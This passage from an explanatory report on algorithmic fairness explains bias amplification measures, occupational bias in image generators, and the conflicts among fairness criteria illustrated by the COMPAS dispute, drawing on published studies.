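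| Result of the experiment | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The group's error is still falling as its records increase | Variance | Collect more records from the group |
| Error has levelled off, and people with the same recorded features have different outcomes | Noise | Measure something new |
| Error has levelled off, but a more flexible model does better | Statistical bias | Change the model |
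| Records from the same place help and records from elsewhere don't | Distribution shift | Find a closer source, or recalibrate |

A gap in error rates between groups can have several causes at once. When Chen and colleagues increased the training data for an income model from 1,000 to 10,000 people, the gap in false negative rates between men and women fell by 40%. Their curves suggested that a gap of about 4 percentage points would remain with unlimited data. Among executives and managers, the model missed 41.2% of high-earning women and 15.7% of high-earning men. In other occupations, it missed 54.3% of high-earning women and 46.1% of high-earning men. One possible reason is that the recorded features explain male managers' salaries better than female managers' salaries. If so, more detailed job categories might help more than extra records.

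Learning curves are least reliable for small groups, which is where developers need them most. *Slice Tuner* (2020) reports tests in which the curve fitted to a small slice of the data changed as the slice grew. Developers should therefore collect data in batches and redraw the curves after each one. Some records are also more useful than others. In a face-recognition experiment, *Balancing Beyond Discrete Categories* (2025) kept only half of the people from one ethnic group at a time. For the African group, accuracy differed by nearly 3 points depending on whether the most or the least typical half was kept.

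### The burden on the people sampled

Oversampling a minority increases the demands on its members. If a group makes up 10% of the population and supplies 19% of the records, its members are about twice as likely as other people to be in the dataset. At 25% they are three times as likely, and at 50% nine times. Rolf and colleagues warn that targeted collection can burden people with surveillance or bypass their consent. A quota adds to the risk because it gives recruiters a reason to seek out people who can't easily refuse.

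Whether this burden is justified depends on how much the group benefits. A falling learning curve is evidence of that benefit, and an organisation can show it to people when asking them to take part. If the curve is flat, collecting more data would intrude on people without improving the system for them. The costs in Harding and colleagues' method can include fair payment and the time needed to explain a study properly, which makes sources that skip these steps look less cheap. But if someone has refused consent, no price can substitute for it.

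Alloula and colleagues acknowledge that organisations could use findings that a group's share of the training data hardly matters as an excuse not to invest in data about marginalised groups. An organisation that argues a group's share hardly matters should publish the results for each group with their uncertainty and ask experts in the field whether the results are plausible. It still needs enough records from the group to test the model.

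Rolf and colleagues point out that a very high recommended allocation for one group may mean that the features or the model suit the majority better, and that changing them would be preferable to collecting more data. If an income model does badly on female managers because its job categories are too broad, adding each person's exact job title would burden women less than recruiting thousands more of them.

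## Measuring bias amplification during training

Bias amplification occurs when a model exaggerates a pattern in its training data, which can happen even if the developer collected enough data from every group. Comparing the model's predictions with its training data helps an auditor tell whether a fault lies in the data or in how the developer turned the data into predictions.

### Picking the likelier answer

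Suppose 66% of the cooking pictures in a dataset show women, and a model has to guess the sex of cooks who are too blurred to give any clue. Its best estimate for each picture is a 66% chance that the cook is a woman. If it must give one answer and always picks the likelier one, it will answer "woman" every time and be right for about 66% of the pictures. A model that instead answered at random, with a 66% chance of "woman", would match the data's proportions but be right only about 55% of the time (0.66² + 0.34²). Rewarding accuracy therefore favors the first model, which amplifies the imbalance in the data.

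The exaggeration arises when a model turns a probability into a single answer, so a model that reports the probability itself adds none. Language models usually draw each word at random, but developers can favour the likelier words by lowering a setting called temperature. If a model gives "she" a probability of 66% and "he" 34%, it will write "she" 66% of the time at a temperature of 1, 79% at 0.5 and always at 0.

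Most pictures do contain clues. Leino, Black and colleagues (2018), in *Feature-wise Bias Amplification*, worked out what the most accurate possible classifier does when the clues are imperfect. Let p be the share of the commoner class and D the distance between the average features of the two classes, in standard deviations. If the features follow bell curves, the share of predictions that go to the commoner class is

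1 − (1 − p) × Φ(β + D/2) − p × Φ(β − D/2), with β = −ln(p / (1 − p)) / D,

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x. The table applies this to the cooking pictures, with p = 0.66.

| Strength of the clues (D) | Share predicted to be women |
|---|---|
| 0 (none) | 100% |
| 0.5 | 91% |
| 1 | 77% |
| 2 | 69% |

Removing this excess would lower accuracy because the classifier already uses the available features optimally. More informative features reduce the excess. The effect also appears in real data that only roughly fit the assumptions. In a dataset on drug use, 78% of people belonged to the larger class, and a simple classifier predicted that class 12 percentage points more often than it occurred.

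### Measuring the cooking example

The standard measure of amplification comes from Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*. They studied about 60,000 pictures of 212 activities, using a model that predicts the activity and the person performing it together. Their bias score for women and cooking is

b = pictures of women cooking / pictures of women or men cooking.

The score was 0.66 in the training data and 0.84 in the model's predictions, an amplification of 0.18. To measure amplification overall, Zhao and colleagues subtracted the training score from the predicted score for each activity's majority sex, then averaged the differences. The average was 0.050 across all activities and 0.072 for those in which one sex made up more than 70% of the training pictures. Men's share of the people "serving" fell from 40% in the training data to 12% in the predictions.

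Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, re-examined the team's results on a second dataset, COCO, which covers everyday objects. The model had labelled 75.6% of the people as men, although the true figure was 71.2%. Moving the threshold so that the two shares matched cut the measured amplification from 0.040 to 0.001, which means almost all of it had come from the choice of threshold.

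They also found three faults in the measure itself:

- **It scores equal exaggerations differently.** Suppose 40 of 50 people in group A do a task and 10 of 50 in group B. A model that wrongly predicts that nobody in B does it scores 0.2. A model that wrongly predicts that everyone in A does it scores 0.033, although each makes ten errors that strengthen the existing pattern.
- **It can mistake a large group for a linked one.** Men appeared in 56% of COCO's pictures with ovens, so the measure treated ovens as a male object. But men made up 71% of the people overall and were less likely than women to appear with an oven. When the model exaggerated the link between women and ovens, the measure recorded a reduction in bias.
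- **It merges two kinds of error.** A model may predict "cooking" because it detects a woman, or "woman" because it detects cooking.

### Separating the two directions

Wang and Russakovsky's replacement calculates two differences for each pair of group and task:

group to task: P(task predicted | group) − P(task | group)

task to group: P(group predicted | task) − P(group | task).

A rise counts as amplification if the group and the task occur together more often than they would by chance; otherwise, a fall counts as amplification. The measure averages each kind of difference over all pairs of group and task.

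In a hypothetical set of 80 pictures, 30 of the 40 women and 10 of the 40 men are painting. One model identifies everyone's sex correctly, but sex influences its predictions of who is painting. Another model detects painting perfectly, but whether a person is painting influences its prediction of their sex.

| | True | Misjudges painting | Misjudges sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women labelled as painting | 30 | 34 | 34 |
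| Men labelled as painting | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| Zhao and colleagues' measure | | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Group to task | | 0.10 | 0 |
| Task to group | | 0 | 0.10 |

The two models need different fixes, but the older measure can't distinguish them. Few applications need to predict sex, so a developer can fix the model that gets sex wrong by removing that prediction. In COCO, men appeared in 70% of the pictures with keyboards but 83% of the pictures in which the model predicted a keyboard. The directional measure showed that this increase came from the model's predictions of sex. The model predicted "man" for 78% of the pictures that had keyboards, but it predicted keyboards too rarely in pictures of men.

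The hiring model from the first section predicts only ratings, so only the group-to-task direction applies. Good ratings went to 50% of group A and 30% of group B, a gap of 20 points. The model selected 50% and 25%, a gap of 25, so it added 5 points. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026), a study of automated scoring of English learners' work, breaks such an increase down into errors:

added gap = (FP_A − FN_A) / N_A − (FP_B − FN_B) / N_B,

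where N is the number of people in each group. In group A, 10 false positives cancel out 10 false negatives. In group B, there are 7 false positives and 12 false negatives, which accounts for the whole 5 points.

The directional measure can also miss bias. *DPA* (2024) shows in simulations that it stays at zero when the training data are balanced, however biased the model is. If half of the women and half of the men are painting, and a model predicts painting for 60% of women and 40% of men, the 10-point rise for women and the 10-point fall for men cancel out. An auditor should therefore check each group's figure as well as the average.

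Chance also affects how much a model amplifies bias. Wang and Russakovsky trained three network designs five times each, with different random starting points. The designs ranked consistently on precision, but their amplification varied so much between runs that the researchers couldn't tell which design was fairest. An auditor therefore needs to test several runs to judge a training method rather than a single trained model.

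### How training adds to the pattern

Picking the more likely answer exaggerates a pattern even when training has worked perfectly. Leino and colleagues found another cause in gradient descent, the usual training method, which improves a model in many small steps. When data are scarce, it gives too much weight to features that predict the label only weakly. This amplifies bias if most of the weak features indicate the same label. In cooking pictures, an apron, a hob and a shelf of spices might each be weak evidence that the person is a woman, and a model that gives them all too much weight will predict "woman" too often.

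In an artificial dataset with two equally common classes and 1,000 weak features that all pointed to one of them, a model predicted that class 24 percentage points too often. A network trained to predict whether a celebrity's face was labeled "attractive" predicted the more common answer 7.7 points too often. Removing the network's weak features cut the excess to 0.2 points and raised accuracy slightly, from 79.6% to 79.9%, so this kind of amplification can be removed without reducing accuracy.

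Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, tested whether models exaggerate a group's link to the label because the group is easier to recognise. They divided pictures of things such as animals and vehicles into two arbitrary classes, then created two groups by inverting some of the pictures, like photographic negatives. In one experiment they inverted 20% of one class and 80% of the other. The networks relied first on inversion, which was easy to detect. Amplification was strongest early in training and fell as the networks learned to recognise the objects.

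When the researchers swapped the roles, so that inversion was the label and the object was the group, the networks weakened the bias early in training instead. When they blended two pictures, one showing the class and the other the group, the networks again amplified the bias only if the group's picture was more visible. A model that recognizes a person's sex in a photo more easily than their occupation is therefore at particular risk of amplifying bias, especially if its developer stops training early.

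Very small networks amplified bias because they could learn little beyond the easy pattern. Networks above a certain size also amplified it, perhaps because they used group membership to become more confident in answers they could already give. The setting with the least amplification was not the most accurate one, so a developer may have to give up some accuracy to reduce amplification. Amplification was low with very little training data, because the networks failed to learn the pattern at all, but beyond a certain point more data also reduced it. These experiments used artificial groups and yes-or-no labels, so the direction of each effect is more useful than its size.

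### What theory can predict

In *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024) use the term differently, to mean that the gap in error between groups is wider under one shared model than under separate models for each group. They measure it by dividing the first gap by the second. If separate models have errors of 10% and 14%, and a shared model has errors of 10% and 18%, the gaps are 4 and 8 percentage points, so the ratio is 2.

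Their mathematical analysis of simplified linear models predicts that the ratio can exceed 1 even if the groups are the same size and the data contain no misleading features, because one set of weights has to fit groups whose features relate differently to the outcome. In their main experiments on training time, the ratio was generally above 1 for models with more parameters than training examples and below 1 for smaller ones. Stopping training early brought the ratio close to 1.

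Sharing one model between groups can also help the group with the higher error rate. In a test on coloured digits, 5% of the red digits and 25% of the green ones had wrong labels. Separate models for each colour had very different error rates, but a shared model did about equally well on both colours because it could learn from the cleaner red labels.

Results like these can't be used to calculate a real model's bias in advance, so developers still have to train the model and measure its bias. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for more research on how training works, argues that no theory yet predicts what change to a dataset would produce a desired change in a model.

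### Occupations in generated images

Most audits of image generators compare the people in the pictures with the real workforce. In July 2025, Contreras gave 13 commercial generators the same 75 requests, each for a person doing a job, without mentioning sex (*Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models*, 2025).

| Type of job | Men in the US workforce | Men in the pictures |
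|---|---|---|
| Stereotypically male | 81.1% | 93.0% |
| Neither | 49.8% | 68.3% |
| Stereotypically female | 17.0% | 22.5% |

Contreras concludes that the generators amplify stereotypes, but a general tendency to show men explains all three rows better. In the last row, pictures of stereotypically female jobs contained slightly more men than the workforce does, whereas exaggerating every stereotype would have produced fewer.

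Men appeared in 73.3% of the pictures from Recraft V3, 66.7% from OpenAI's GPT Image 1, 52.0% from Google's Imagen 4 and 46.7% from Runway's Gen-4. With 75 pictures per generator, each figure has a margin of error of about 11 points, so only the large differences are reliable. A model with an overall share near 50% could still show only men in some jobs and only women in others. Contreras works for a company that sells such tests, though the automated labels matched a human check of 140 pictures 96% of the time.

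Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, found that four generations of Stable Diffusion, the open image generator trained on LAION's collections, all underrepresented women. They generated 8,000 pictures of 20 occupations. Women's share of the pictures fell short of their share of the US workforce by an average of 27 percentage points in version 1.5, 28 in 2.1, 31 in SDXL and 20 in version 3 Medium. Women make up 92% of American hair stylists but only 31% of those in SDXL's pictures. Version 3 Medium had the smallest average gap but was worse than earlier versions for some jobs. Men made up 98% of its pilots, compared with 80% to 88% in earlier versions.

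The newest generators in these two studies date from the summer of 2025, so neither study shows how later ones behave. The studies do show that a newer model isn't necessarily fairer.

### Prompts, captions and sampling settings

A gap between pictures and the workforce doesn't show that training amplified anything, because the training pictures may have had the same gap. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, compared Stable Diffusion 1.4 with its own training data for 62 occupations. Their measure is

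amplification = |G − 50| − |T − 50|,

where G and T are the percentages of women in the generated and training pictures. It averaged 12.6 points when they took a random sample of 500 training pictures for each occupation from those whose captions mentioned it.

Much of the measured amplification came from a mismatch between the prompts and the training captions. Researchers' prompts leave out sex, but about 60% of the captions stated it, especially when the person's sex was unusual for the job. Captions mentioned sex for 68% of female mechanics and 30% of male ones. In the paper's example, women made up 25% of the engineers in the training pictures, but only 10% of those whose captions didn't mention sex. Women also made up 10% of the generated engineers, so the model's output matched the training pictures whose captions were most like the prompt.

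| Comparison | Average amplification |
|---|---|
| Captions that mention the occupation | 12.6 points |
| Captions that don't mention sex | 8.7 |
| Captions worded most like the prompts | 6.8 |
| Both restrictions | 4.4 |
| Captions themselves used as prompts | 0.7 |

The last figure is a lower bound because many captions mentioned the person's sex. Among those that didn't, amplification was still only 2.1 points. Seshadri and colleagues therefore have good evidence that most of the apparent amplification in this model came from mismatched text, though some remains unexplained.

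This result changes the explanation of the bias more than it changes the harm. People who type "an engineer" still get pictures in which 10% of the engineers are women. A developer could respond by rewriting captions to resemble real requests, which would be pointless if the training algorithm caused the whole problem.

Settings chosen after training also matter. Stable Diffusion starts from random noise and removes it step by step. At each step it estimates the correction twice, with and without the prompt, and a setting called guidance enlarges the difference:

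correction = without prompt + (1 + w) × (with prompt − without prompt).

A higher w produces pictures that fit the prompt better but vary less, so more of them show the typical case. Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025), in *How I Met Your Bias*, trained models on small datasets with a known bias and found that the same model's output could be less biased than its training data at low guidance and more biased at high guidance. The number of steps had a similar effect. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, men's share of pictures of lawyers varied from 94.9% to 98.7% with the number of steps, and it kept rising after picture quality had levelled off. Gupta and Brown used one guidance setting for all four versions, so other settings might change their ranking. An auditor should test a generator with the settings its users will have.

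### Baselines for language models

The choice of baseline can reverse the conclusion about whether a language model amplifies bias. Wang and Russakovsky had FitBERT, an early model that fills in blanks, choose pronouns for people in various occupations. They compared the same choices with three baselines.

| Baseline | Task-to-group amplification |
|---|---|
| "He" and "she" equally common | 0.137 |
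| Pronouns and occupations in Wikipedia, part of the training data | 0.037 |
| US workforce, 2016 | −0.125 |

The model reduced bias when measured against the workforce figures, but it favoured "he" overall. This preference strengthened the link between sex and some occupations and weakened it for others, and these effects offset each other in the average.

*Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) reports that studies typically find stronger biases in language models' output than in the training data or the people who wrote that data, and that many of these biases are growing with each generation of models. The finding covers many kinds of bias, so it doesn't establish how much current chatbots exaggerate occupational stereotypes. Outsiders can't compare a closed model's output with its training data.

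A model can also form associations that its training data don't support. *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (2026) reports that the associations of ClinicalBERT, a language model for medical notes, contradicted its training notes in 65.6% of cases, and in 80% for Black patients. The audit calls this amplification, but an association that contradicts the notes is a new bias rather than a stronger version of one already in them. It may come from the general text used to train the earlier model on which ClinicalBERT was built.

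### When faithful reproduction is unjust

An amplification of zero means only that a model reproduces the pattern in its data. If the hiring model predicted every manager's rating perfectly, it would select 50% of group A and 30% of group B. Its amplification would be zero and its impact ratio would be 0.6, even if the managers had underrated group B. As Dehdashtian and colleagues point out, reducing amplification does not lower bias below the level already in the training set.

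The measure therefore suits tasks whose labels an auditor has good reason to trust, such as whether a picture contains a keyboard. It is a poor guide for predictions about people's futures. Wang and Russakovsky calculated it for COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, and found almost no amplification at nearly every threshold, even though the false positive rates of the two racial groups they compared differed widely at all realistic thresholds.

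An organisation that considers the pattern in its data unjust needs negative amplification, meaning that group and outcome are less strongly linked in the model's predictions than in the data. Hall and colleagues warn that this can involve rejecting qualified members of the advantaged group while accepting similarly qualified members of the other group, and that scores may then no longer be calibrated within each group.

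## Choosing between conflicting fairness criteria

An organisation that does not want its model to copy the pattern in its data must choose a different one. Researchers have proposed dozens of options, called fairness criteria, most of which require some rate to be equal across groups. Five dominate the debate, but no useful model can satisfy all five when groups have different base rates, so an auditor needs to know what each one protects.

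### Five criteria and the claims behind them

In the formulas below, Y is the label, R is the score, and D is the decision, which is 1 for people the system selects or flags. P(D = 1 | A) is the share of group A with D = 1.

- **Demographic parity** requires equal selection rates: P(D = 1 | A) = P(D = 1 | B). Its supporters believe that each group should receive the same share of a good, whatever the records show about its members.
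- **Equal opportunity** requires equal false negative rates: P(D = 1 | Y = 1, A) = P(D = 1 | Y = 1, B). The claim is that qualified people deserve the same chance in every group.
- **Equalized odds** adds equal false positive rates: P(D = 1 | Y = 0, A) = P(D = 1 | Y = 0, B). The claim is that people who behave alike should face the same risk of a mistake.
- **Predictive parity** requires an equal positive predictive value (PPV), the share of selected people whose label is positive: P(Y = 1 | D = 1, A) = P(Y = 1 | D = 1, B). The claim is that a positive decision should be equally well founded in every group.
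- **Group calibration** requires P(Y = 1 | R = p, A) = P(Y = 1 | R = p, B) = p for every score p. The claim is that a score should be equally good evidence about anyone who receives it.

The hiring model from the first section fails all four criteria that can be tested from its table of counts. Its selection rate and both error rates differ between the groups, and its PPV is 80% in A and 72% in B. Testing calibration would require the individual scores.

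Two other criteria concern individuals. Individual fairness, as *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) defines it, requires similar predictions for similar people. Someone must then decide who is similar. If a bank rejects a Black applicant and accepts a White one with a higher income, the two differ in a relevant way only if income is a fair basis for comparison. Counterfactual fairness requires that the decision about a person would have been the same had they belonged to another group. Testing this requires a model of everything that group membership causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* describes critics who doubt that anyone can separate race from its social consequences.

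### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS scores defendants from 1 to 10 using their answers to a questionnaire, which does not ask about race. American courts use the scores in decisions about bail, sentencing and parole. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared the scores of more than 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their records over the two years after they were scored. It counted scores above 4 as high risk. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016) describes the method.

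| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (new arrest within two years) | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| PPV | about 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants because, among defendants who were not rearrested, Black defendants were 1.9 times as likely as White defendants to be labeled high-risk. Northpointe, the developer, replied that COMPAS satisfied predictive parity. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp defended COMPAS in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, arguing that its scores were calibrated for both races.

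ProPublica and Northpointe both described the data correctly. ProPublica counted how many of the people with no new arrest had a high-risk label, and Northpointe counted how many of the people with a high-risk label had a new arrest. A defendant who will not be arrested again cares about ProPublica's figure, while a judge who has just read a score needs Northpointe's.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, checked whether criminal history explained the gap in false positives. Among defendants with no new arrest, the odds of a high-risk label were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for White ones. They were still 1.7 times as high after she adjusted for age, sex, previous offences and the seriousness of the charge.

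ProPublica's data also contained a processing error, which raised the overall two-year base rate from 36.2% to 45.1% (Barenstein, 2019, *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*). The base rates and PPVs in the table are therefore probably too high, but the error had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates.

### Chouldechova's identity

Chouldechova showed that the gap in error rates was unavoidable, given predictive parity and different base rates. Take a group of N people with base rate p. The proof has three steps:

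1. The group has pN true positives, and the model finds a share 1 − FNR of them, so TP = pN × (1 − FNR).
2. PPV is TP / (TP + FP), so FP = TP × (1 − PPV) / PPV.
3. The group has (1 − p)N true negatives, so FPR = FP / ((1 − p)N).

Combining them gives

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR).

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. The table shows the calculation for two groups of 1,000 people, each with a PPV of 70% and an FNR of 30%.

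| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 30% |
| True positives found | 350 of 500 | 210 of 300 |
| People flagged | 500 | 300 |
| False positives | 150 | 90 |
| People whose true label is negative | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 12.9% |

A developer can close the gap in false positive rates only by creating a gap in another measure. Cutting group 1's false positive rate to 12.9% while keeping the same PPV would require missing 70% of its actual positives instead of 30%. Allowing false positive and false negative rates of 30% in both groups would reduce group 2's PPV to 50%, so half the people flagged in that group would be flagged wrongly.

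Chouldechova found a similar trade-off in the COMPAS data. Lowering the Black false positive rate to match the White rate, while keeping positive predictive value (PPV) equal, would have raised the Black false negative rate from 28% to around 70%. She suggests that letting PPV differ may be preferable, at least in some cases, because even a small difference allows much more choice over the error rates.

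### The theorem for scores

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for scores instead of yes-or-no decisions. They required scores to be calibrated within each group and balanced in two ways. People with positive labels must have the same average score in both groups, and so must people with negative labels. A model can meet all three requirements only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates.

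A short argument shows why. Let x be the average score of people with positive labels and y that of people with negative labels. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so px + (1 − p)y = p, which rearranges to

y = p / (1 − p) × (1 − x).

If two groups share the same x and y but have different values of p, the equation can hold for both only if x = 1 and y = 0, which means prediction is perfect. The argument doesn't depend on where the scores come from, so it applies to judges and doctors as well as to software.

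Replacing calibration with a weaker requirement does not avoid the conflict. One such requirement is that differences between groups' average scores match differences in their base rates. In *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds*, Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024) proved that this requirement also conflicts with equalized odds except in trivial cases.

Demographic parity conflicts with equalized odds too. Under equalized odds, both groups have the same true positive rate (TPR, or 1 − FNR) and the same FPR, so the gap between their selection rates is

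(p₁ − p₂) × (TPR − FPR).

Suppose two groups have base rates of 50% and 30%, and a model satisfies equalized odds with a true positive rate of 70% and a false positive rate of 30% in both. It selects 50% of the first group and 42% of the second, so it misses demographic parity by 8 percentage points. The gap disappears only if the base rates match or the model selects people with positive and negative labels equally often, which would make it useless. Bargh (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, therefore advises checking base rates before relying on demographic parity.

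Removing information about groups from the features does not resolve the conflict between fairness criteria. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) shows that when base rates differ between groups, features that are independent of group membership both overall and among people with the same label cannot predict the label at all.

### Settling for approximate equality

The identity concerns exact equality, which few organisations demand. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, asked how much the conflict eases if rates may differ by a few points. They began with false positive rates, false negative rates and overall accuracy. If γ is the tolerance and ε is the gap in base rates, the share of all combinations of FPR and FNR that remain possible is

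4γ/ε − 4γ²/ε².

With a 20-point gap in base rates, 75% of combinations remain possible at a 5-point tolerance and 19% at a 1-point tolerance, though many of these combinations describe poor models. When Bell and colleagues replaced accuracy with PPV, they had to count solutions by computer, and they found many at a 5-point tolerance as long as base rates differed by less than about 20 points.

Better predictions make the compromise easier. In the example of two groups of 1,000, a model with PPVs of 90% and 85% and an FNR of 30% in both groups would have false positive rates of 7.8% and 5.3%, so every gap would be within 5 points. With PPVs of 72.5% and 67.5%, the model could keep the gaps that small only by missing at least 60% of the actual positives in each group.

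Bell and colleagues also ran tests on real data. For each task, they searched for a list of people that approximately satisfied the three criteria and in which 30% were false positives.

| Task and groups | Base rates | Share of people the list could contain |
|---|---|---|
| Loan default in Taiwan, by sex | 21% and 24% | Any |
| Travel time in New York, by race | 49% to 69% | 5% to 55% |
| Diabetes in Bangladesh, by sex | 90% and 45% | 5% to 10% |
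| Ukrainian exam, by sex | 4% and 11% | None |
| German exam in Ukraine, rural and urban | 27% and 9% | None |

The search used the true outcomes, so it shows that a suitable list exists, but a model may not be able to find that list from the features. A tolerance in percentage points can also hide a large relative difference. False positive rates of 7.8% in group 1 and 5.3% in group 2 differ by 2.5 percentage points, but a person with a negative label is almost 1.5 times as likely to be flagged in group 1 as in group 2. Even so, the results are a good reason to measure how much the criteria conflict in a particular system before giving up any of them.

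### When error rates mislead

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, doubt that error rates are worth equalising. They would usually have decision-makers estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and apply one threshold to everyone. In detention decisions, the threshold is the harm of detaining a person divided by the benefit of preventing a crime. A society willing to detain four people to prevent one violent crime would set it at 25%. Under this rule, two people with the same risk get the same decision, but groups with different distributions of risk will have different error rates.

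In Broward County, 21% of Black defendants and 12% of White defendants were rearrested for a violent offence. Corbett-Davies and Goel built a model that ranked defendants about equally well in both groups, with AUCs of 0.76 and 0.75, yet the false positive rate was much higher for Black defendants. Equalising the rates with the smallest overall loss would require detaining White defendants at an estimated risk of 17% or more and Black defendants at 31% or more. (The paper swaps these two figures, but its next sentence makes the error clear.) Some White defendants would then go to jail while Black defendants with a higher estimated risk went free.

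The researchers also equalised the false positive rates by making the model worse. They discarded information about Black defendants until the AUC for that group fell to 0.57, barely better than guessing. As a result, the Black defendants whom the model picked for detention were no longer the riskiest ones. Achieving equality by making someone's results worse is called levelling down.

A false positive rate can improve when a group's treatment gets worse. Suppose a model flags 210 of the 700 Black defendants who would not be arrested again, a rate of 30%. Police then begin arresting people for minor drug offences, which adds 300 low-risk Black defendants whom the court releases. The rate falls to 21% (210 of 1,000), although no defendant is better off.

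These examples show that a gap in error rates does not prove discrimination and that closing it can do harm. But the gap can measure a real burden. If a high-risk label added 30 days in jail, the COMPAS figures imply that Black defendants with no new arrest would serve an average of 6.4 more days than White defendants with no new arrest. A single threshold is fair only if the risk estimates are sound and a given mistake is equally harmful to anyone it affects. Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge that if detention did more damage to Black defendants, separate thresholds might be justified.

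Calibration is not enough to ensure fairness. A bank could score applicants only by postcode and ignore their incomes and credit histories. If Black and White residents of each postcode default equally often, the scores are calibrated, yet the bank can use them to reject creditworthy Black applicants who live in poor areas.

### Is calibration the only true requirement?

The philosopher Brian Hedden argues in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021) that only one of eleven statistical criteria, group calibration, could be necessary for fairness. He imagines people who each receive a coin labelled with its chance of landing heads and are randomly assigned to one of two rooms. A program reads each label, reports it as the person's score and predicts heads if the score exceeds 0.5. Nobody could predict better, and the program ignores which room a person is in.

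| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 at 0.75, 8 at 0.125 | 10 at 0.6, 10 at 0.4 |
| Base rate of heads | 50% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| PPV | 75% | 60% |
| Share predicted heads | 60% | 50% |

The program violates every criterion except group calibration, even though the base rates are equal, because Room A has more coins that are easy to predict. Hedden concludes that violating the other criteria cannot in itself make a prediction unfair.

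*Does calibration mean what they say it means* (Hu, 2024) disputes the usual argument for giving calibration special status, that a calibrated score "means the same thing" for everyone. A person belongs to many groups at once, and only a perfect model is calibrated for all of them. COMPAS scores, for example, were roughly calibrated by race, but Corbett-Davies and Goel found that fewer than 50% of women with a score of 7 reoffended, compared with more than 60% of men. A Black woman's score of 7 therefore implied a different chance of reoffending depending on whether she was considered as a Black defendant or as a woman. Auditors can sensibly respond by checking calibration for the groups that matter most socially, but they can then no longer claim that calibration guarantees each individual a score with a fixed meaning.

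Other critics reject the comparison with coins. In *People are not coins*, Hertweck (2023) summarises a paper arguing that morally different types of prediction need different fairness criteria. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Grant points out that disadvantaged people often have fewer of the features that predict good outcomes. A poor person who would repay a loan may be unable to prove it, because the lender's data mostly describe the neighbourhood. The people in Hedden's rooms don't have this problem because every coin is accurately labelled.

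Hedden's argument is sound but narrow. It concerns predictions, not the decisions people base on them, and he allows that a gap in error rates may be evidence of unfairness. Auditors examine decisions and look for such evidence, so they still have reason to measure error rates. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) reaches a similar position from an opposing starting point. He regards all such measures as diagnostics that can reveal a discriminatory system, never as constraints for a developer to satisfy.

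### Changing the decision or the base rates

Each of these replies takes the decision and the base rates as given. *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (Green, 2021) argues that this is the main mistake, because reformers can work to change both. The conflict is serious in pretrial detention because social conditions have produced different base rates and because a high score can lead to jail. Access to education, welfare and housing reduces crime and could narrow the gap in base rates. Courts can also respond to risk with support instead of jail, or detain fewer people. Green cites several jurisdictions that stopped seeking pretrial detention for misdemeanours and non-violent felonies and saw no increase in reoffending.

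An auditor has more options if the policy around a model can change as well as the model itself. An employer facing a trade-off between false negatives in group B and poor hires could interview more people, which takes a few hours of managers' time and makes the choice of threshold less important. The impossibility theorems still apply, so if base rates differ, a model used to offer support will have unequal error rates just as a model used for detention does, but the errors will do less damage. Some policy changes are also too slow to help a judge with tomorrow's defendants, since housing policy takes years to work.

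Narayanan asks whether COMPAS would have been just if ProPublica had found no racial gap. Detaining people for crimes they have not committed is open to objection whatever the error rates. He makes a similar point about hiring software. Its makers advertise that it has passed bias audits, but as far as he knows, they have not let outsiders test whether it predicts job performance. Passing a test of demographic parity or equalized odds is worth little without evidence that the system works, because a program that picked applicants at random would pass both.

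### Which errors hurt vulnerable groups

The harm from an error depends on what happens after the prediction. The first, second and fourth rows below are based on *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the third on Bell and colleagues, and the last on Chouldechova.

| Decision | Main concern | Criterion that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Detention before trial | Jailing someone who would not have offended | Equal false positive rates |
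| Medical screening that leads to a second test | Missing an illness | Equal false negative rates |
| Extra tutoring for pupils at risk of failing | Passing over a pupil who needs help | Equal false negative rates |
| A score that a doctor compares with one threshold | Misreading the score | Group calibration |
| Jobs or university places, where society wants equal access | Shutting a group out | Demographic parity |

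The same model can be harmful in one use and helpful in another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that COMPAS's extra false positives seem unfair to Black inmates if they lead to prison, but not if they lead to useful services. The same error can also harm one group more than another, since excessive bail is worse for someone who cannot pay it.

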